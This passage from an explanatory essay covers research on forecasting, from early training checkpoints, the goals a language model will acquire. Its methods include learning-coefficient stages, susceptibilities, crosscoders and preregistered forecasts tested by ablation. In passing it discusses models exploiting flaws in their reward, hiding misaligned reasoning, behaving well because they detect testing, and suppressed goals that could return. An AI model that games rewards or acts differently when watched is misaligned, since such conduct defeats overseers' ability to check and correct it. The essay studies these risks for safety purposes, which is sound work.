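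Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead change the weights at random, with a pull that keeps them near the checkpoint, and record how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss under the random changes − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the random changes favour settings with a low loss. In the disc example, each weight contributes ½ to the estimate, which gives the correct answer of 1.

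Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate as a 3-million-parameter language model trained, and used changes in the estimate to divide training into five stages. In the first, which ended around step 900 of 50,000, the model learned which tokens commonly follow which. In the second, it learned longer common phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage, which ended around step 9,000, and induction heads formed in the fourth, which ended around step 17,500. The fifth lasted until the end of training.

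The stages match events that researchers could check by other means, so the estimate responds to real changes in structure. But it is a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't show what changed or where. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened. The whole network can also change sharply when no single part does, because many heads can gradually become induction-like and together have an abrupt effect.

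### How a head responds to a shift in the data

Susceptibilities give more detail. Suppose one kind of text becomes slightly more common in the training data, and let h be the size of the shift. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the same kind of random changes to the weights. It measures how much φ would respond to the shift. Researchers don't have to retrain the model to find out, because for large n this is approximately

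χ = −Cov(φ, dL/dh)

where L is the loss on the shifted data. They only need to see whether φ and dL/dh rise and fall together as the weights vary.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, applied this to single attention heads. They let φ be the rise in the overall loss when only one head's weights change. If the data shifts towards one token in one context, and ℓ is the loss on that token, the new loss is (1 − h)L + hℓ. Its derivative is ℓ − L, so

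χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

When the value is negative, changes to the head that make this token less likely also tend to worsen the model's overall performance, as we would expect if the head helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

Wang and colleagues used Hoogland's model, which has 16 heads, so each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They plotted the tokens in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together, and coloured each point by token type. They call the long, thin shape that results the "rainbow serpent". A token's position along its length depends mostly on whether the heads as a whole promote or suppress that token. At step 900, this axis accounted for 98.8% of the variation between tokens, and there was little separation by type.

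Over the next 8,000 steps, the types began to separate. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that complete a repeated pair moved away from the others, and the serpent thickened. A group of spaces and newlines also broke away from the body. Wang and colleagues call this group the "spacing fin" and connect it to a mechanism for counting spacing tokens. Earlier studies of the same model had missed it.

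The fin is the more encouraging result for forecasting goals, because the researchers found it without designing a test for it. But it was fairly easy to find, since spaces are common and this model's tokenizer often makes them separate tokens. A goal could be harder to find, because it might affect only a few choices in a long task, and those choices needn't share any type of token.

UMAP can also distort how data looks, for example by making groups appear equally dense when they aren't. Wang and colleagues therefore relied on large-scale patterns in which points were near which others, and checked them against average susceptibilities for each type of token. Three more models, trained from different starting weights with the data in a different order, developed in much the same way. At least for this small model, someone who had watched one run could have predicted a good deal about the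 others.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16-by-16 grids of varying density, in which the filled squares always included a connected path from bottom to top. The model could in principle infer that some squares had to be filled, because otherwise no path would be possible. The susceptibility of the loss at these squares suggested that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. Hitchcock and colleagues then retrained the model on different mixtures of grids, and it learned the rule faster when the mixture had a larger share of sparse grids.

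In another network, which simulated colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign when the network became able to handle collisions. As is usual with such evidence, the match was found in retrospect. The grid experiment is better evidence because the retraining could have contradicted the prediction. But that prediction was about which data would help the model learn, and a forecast about reuse has to predict which parts of the network the model will use.

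### Following one feature through training

Directions rotate during training, so a forecaster needs some way to recognise an old direction in a later checkpoint. The crosscoders that researchers use to compare base and post-trained models can also compare many checkpoints from one run. For each piece of text, a crosscoder reads the activations from every checkpoint and computes one shared list of feature strengths, f. It then rebuilds the activations a at each checkpoint t from that list:

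aₜ ≈ bₜ + f₁d₁ₜ + f₂d₂ₜ + …

Here bₜ is a constant vector. Each feature has a single strength for the text but a separate direction, d, at every checkpoint. If d has almost no length at a checkpoint, that checkpoint probably doesn't represent the feature.

If a feature's direction has lengths of 0.02, 0.05, 0.9 and 1.1 at four consecutive checkpoints, the feature seems to have appeared between the second and the third. If the length later falls back to nearly zero, the feature has vanished. If the length holds steady and the cosine similarity between the directions at consecutive checkpoints is only 0.6, the feature has persisted, but its direction has rotated.

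Deniz Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from open models and found features that appeared, lasted and vanished during pretraining. They also measured when individual features began to matter causally for grammatical tasks, which is closer to the evidence needed to show reuse. Xuyang Ge and colleagues followed features through the training of Pythia models. Most began to form around the same point, and more complex ones tended to form later. If goals depend on complex features, a very early checkpoint may not yet contain the features a forecaster would need to identify.

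The shrinking that made old features look new after chat training can happen here too, and could make a feature seem to appear later than it did. Training a crosscoder on the whole run also creates a problem for forecasting, because the final checkpoint may influence which features it finds in the early ones. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose features using a crosscoder trained only on the checkpoints available at the time, then match them to the final model.

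### Making a forecast that can fail

Most existing forecasts are about behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe one method that fine-tunes small models on a task and uses the results to predict whether an ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Another extrapolates from a small sample of queries to estimate how often a model will do something rare and harmful, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis, over up to a thousand times more queries. A third uses measurements from preference training, such as how uncertain the reward model is, to predict whether the model will later exploit flaws in its reward. Its predictions have an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

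These methods could be very useful to developers whether or not reuse is common, because none of them depends on where in the network a behaviour comes from. To test the reuse hypothesis, a forecast has to specify where in the network the behaviour will come from.

Suppose developers plan to train an assistant with reinforcement learning on long tasks. Before training starts, researchers write down which goal they expect it to acquire and what behaviour would show that it has the goal, including what it should do when its first route is blocked. They name the attention heads or directions they expect the goal to depend on. They also fix the method for finding the final circuit, the circuit's size, the unrelated tasks for comparison and the result that would count as a failure. They register all this with someone outside the project. After training, a second team that hasn't seen the prediction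 looks for the heads that matter.

Researchers would name different components depending on their theory of how goals form. One might name a direction that represents story characters with the same goal, and another might name the representation of an early proxy. A researcher who expects reinforcement learning to build new circuitry can't name its parts in advance, but can predict that the other researchers' lists will do no better than the baseline.

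Suppose the model has 1,024 attention heads, the researchers name 20, and 30 later turn out to matter. If they had picked their 20 at random, the expected overlap would be

20 × 30 / 1,024 ≈ 0.6 heads

If six of the named heads are among the 30, the forecast looks very successful, because random picks would do that well only about once in 90,000 attempts.

But some heads matter for almost every task, so random picks are the wrong comparison. Suppose circuits of the same size for unrelated tasks contain four of the predicted heads on average. Each predicted head then has about a 20% chance of appearing in any given circuit. If the heads were independent, an unrelated task would match six or more of them about one time in five. The researchers would need nine matches to bring that down to one in a hundred. In practice, heads that work together tend to appear in the same circuits, which makes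 high counts by chance more likely. It would be safer to measure the overlap for a hundred unrelated tasks and count how many have six or more matches.

If the same four heads turn up every time, they are probably general-purpose parts, such as attention sinks, and the researchers should drop them from both lists. That leaves 16 named heads and 26 that matter, with two in common. Sixteen heads picked at random would include at least two of the 26 about 6% of the time, so the evidence is still weak.

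Ablation can provide much stronger evidence than overlap. For example, when researchers block the obvious route to the outcome, an assistant might look for another in 80% of runs. Ablating the 20 heads named in the forecast lowers this to 30%, while ablating 20 other heads of similar general importance lowers it only to 70%. If the assistant can still get around obstacles in other tasks with the named heads ablated, those heads are specific to the goal. If it can't, they are probably part of its general machinery for pursuing goals, and the forecast correctly predicted a skill but not the goal.

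To test a direction, the researchers would add it to the finished model and check whether the model pursues the outcome more persistently than it does with random directions of the same length. They would also remove the direction to check that the model normally relies on it. The closest result to such a forecast so far is that early persona vectors transfer to finished assistants, although a prediction for Apertus based on the Olmo 3 results would have failed for the evil vector.

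### How predictable is the answer at all?

A forecast can fail because the researchers misread the checkpoint or because the checkpoint doesn't settle the outcome. To tell these apart, they could make several copies of the checkpoint and finish training each one with the data in a different order. If the goal ends up depending on the same heads in nearly every copy, the checkpoint contained the information needed to predict them. If it depends on different heads each time, no tool could have identified them from that checkpoint, though a forecast about a direction or an algorithm might still succeed. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing runs for a similar reason. They cite work by Oskar van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages in runs with different random seeds, although a few runs differed substantially.

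The timing of the forecast matters too. Kendiukhov describes research on how models acquire new facts during further pretraining. A rough circuit forms quickly, and its connections keep changing until a certain point, after which training mostly makes the circuit more efficient. If goals form in the same way, a forecast made before that point may include parts that later drop out, while one made afterwards is more likely to be right but gives developers less warning. Researchers could make forecasts at several checkpoints and report how accuracy improves closer to the end of training.

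Acting on a warning makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right. Barez and colleagues outline a loop in which developers monitor some internal quantity, decide in advance what range is acceptable, change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint if the quantity leaves that range, and then test the model again. If the unwanted goal never appears, either the intervention worked or the warning was false. Developers would need to keep training one copy without the intervention to find out which, but this is expensive and, if the warning was right, produces a model with the goal they were trying to prevent. They could do this with small models. No published system has run the whole loop at scale, although researchers have demonstrated separate steps. For example, steering along a persona vector during fine-tuning can limit how much of the corresponding trait the model acquires.

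### Why a goal is harder to forecast than an induction head

The induction circuit is the obvious place to practise forecasting, because the test with repeated random tokens works at any checkpoint. In the models Xu studied, a forecaster who named the early induction heads would have found most of the final ones.

Nobody knows of a comparable test for a goal, since assistants with different goals may behave identically. The lack of a test affects the scoring as well as the forecast. The 30 heads in the example were found by comparing runs in which the model did and didn't pursue the outcome. If those runs really differed in confidence or in how well the model understood the task, the 30 heads are involved in something other than the goal, and even a forecast that matched them perfectly would not be evidence about the goal.

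Progress measures, the quantities that track a growing circuit in grokking, have the same weakness. Researchers could build one for modular addition because they knew exactly how the finished network added. To build one for a goal, they would first need to find the goal in at least one model and understand how it works. They could perhaps develop the measure on a model trained to have a known goal, but a goal that developers add deliberately may not form the same way as one that arises by accident.

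The networks studied by Wang and by Hitchcock are also very small, with 3 million and 15 million parameters, and neither is an assistant that could pursue a goal over a long task. Estimating a susceptibility for every head requires sampling many versions of the weights, and large models have far more heads. Open projects such as Olmo and Pythia publish checkpoints, but few are available for the most capable models, so for now only the companies that train those models could test forecasts on them.

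### Do forecasts need a full account of the mechanism?

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

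This makes researchers less likely to try some forecasts soon. To test Hubinger's account properly, for example, they would have to trace how a proxy, the model's knowledge of its training and its planning combine to produce good behaviour, which requires something close to a full account of the mechanism. To test a forecast about a direction, they only have to extract the direction, follow it and test its effect. They don't have to know how the rest of the network uses it.

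In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, gives an example in which a simple method was enough. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic could investigate this using a direction computed from a simple difference in activations, and a nearly complete understanding of the model would have added little.

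Lindsey also says that the team wants to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models, so forecasting itself is still a priority. But when a forecast fails, it is hard to tell why without knowing the mechanism. Suppose a direction found for some goal early in training has no effect on the finished model. The direction may have rotated, other components may have taken over, or a new mechanism may be suppressing its effect. The last case could be dangerous, because the goal might return if the suppression failed. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the circuit around the direction, though probably not of the whole network.

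Others think a fuller account is still possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that they can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

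Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers making forecasts wouldn't need a crosscoder to find a neuron again at a later checkpoint, because its position stays the same. They would still have to check what the neuron does, since one that detects German at one checkpoint may no longer do so at the next.
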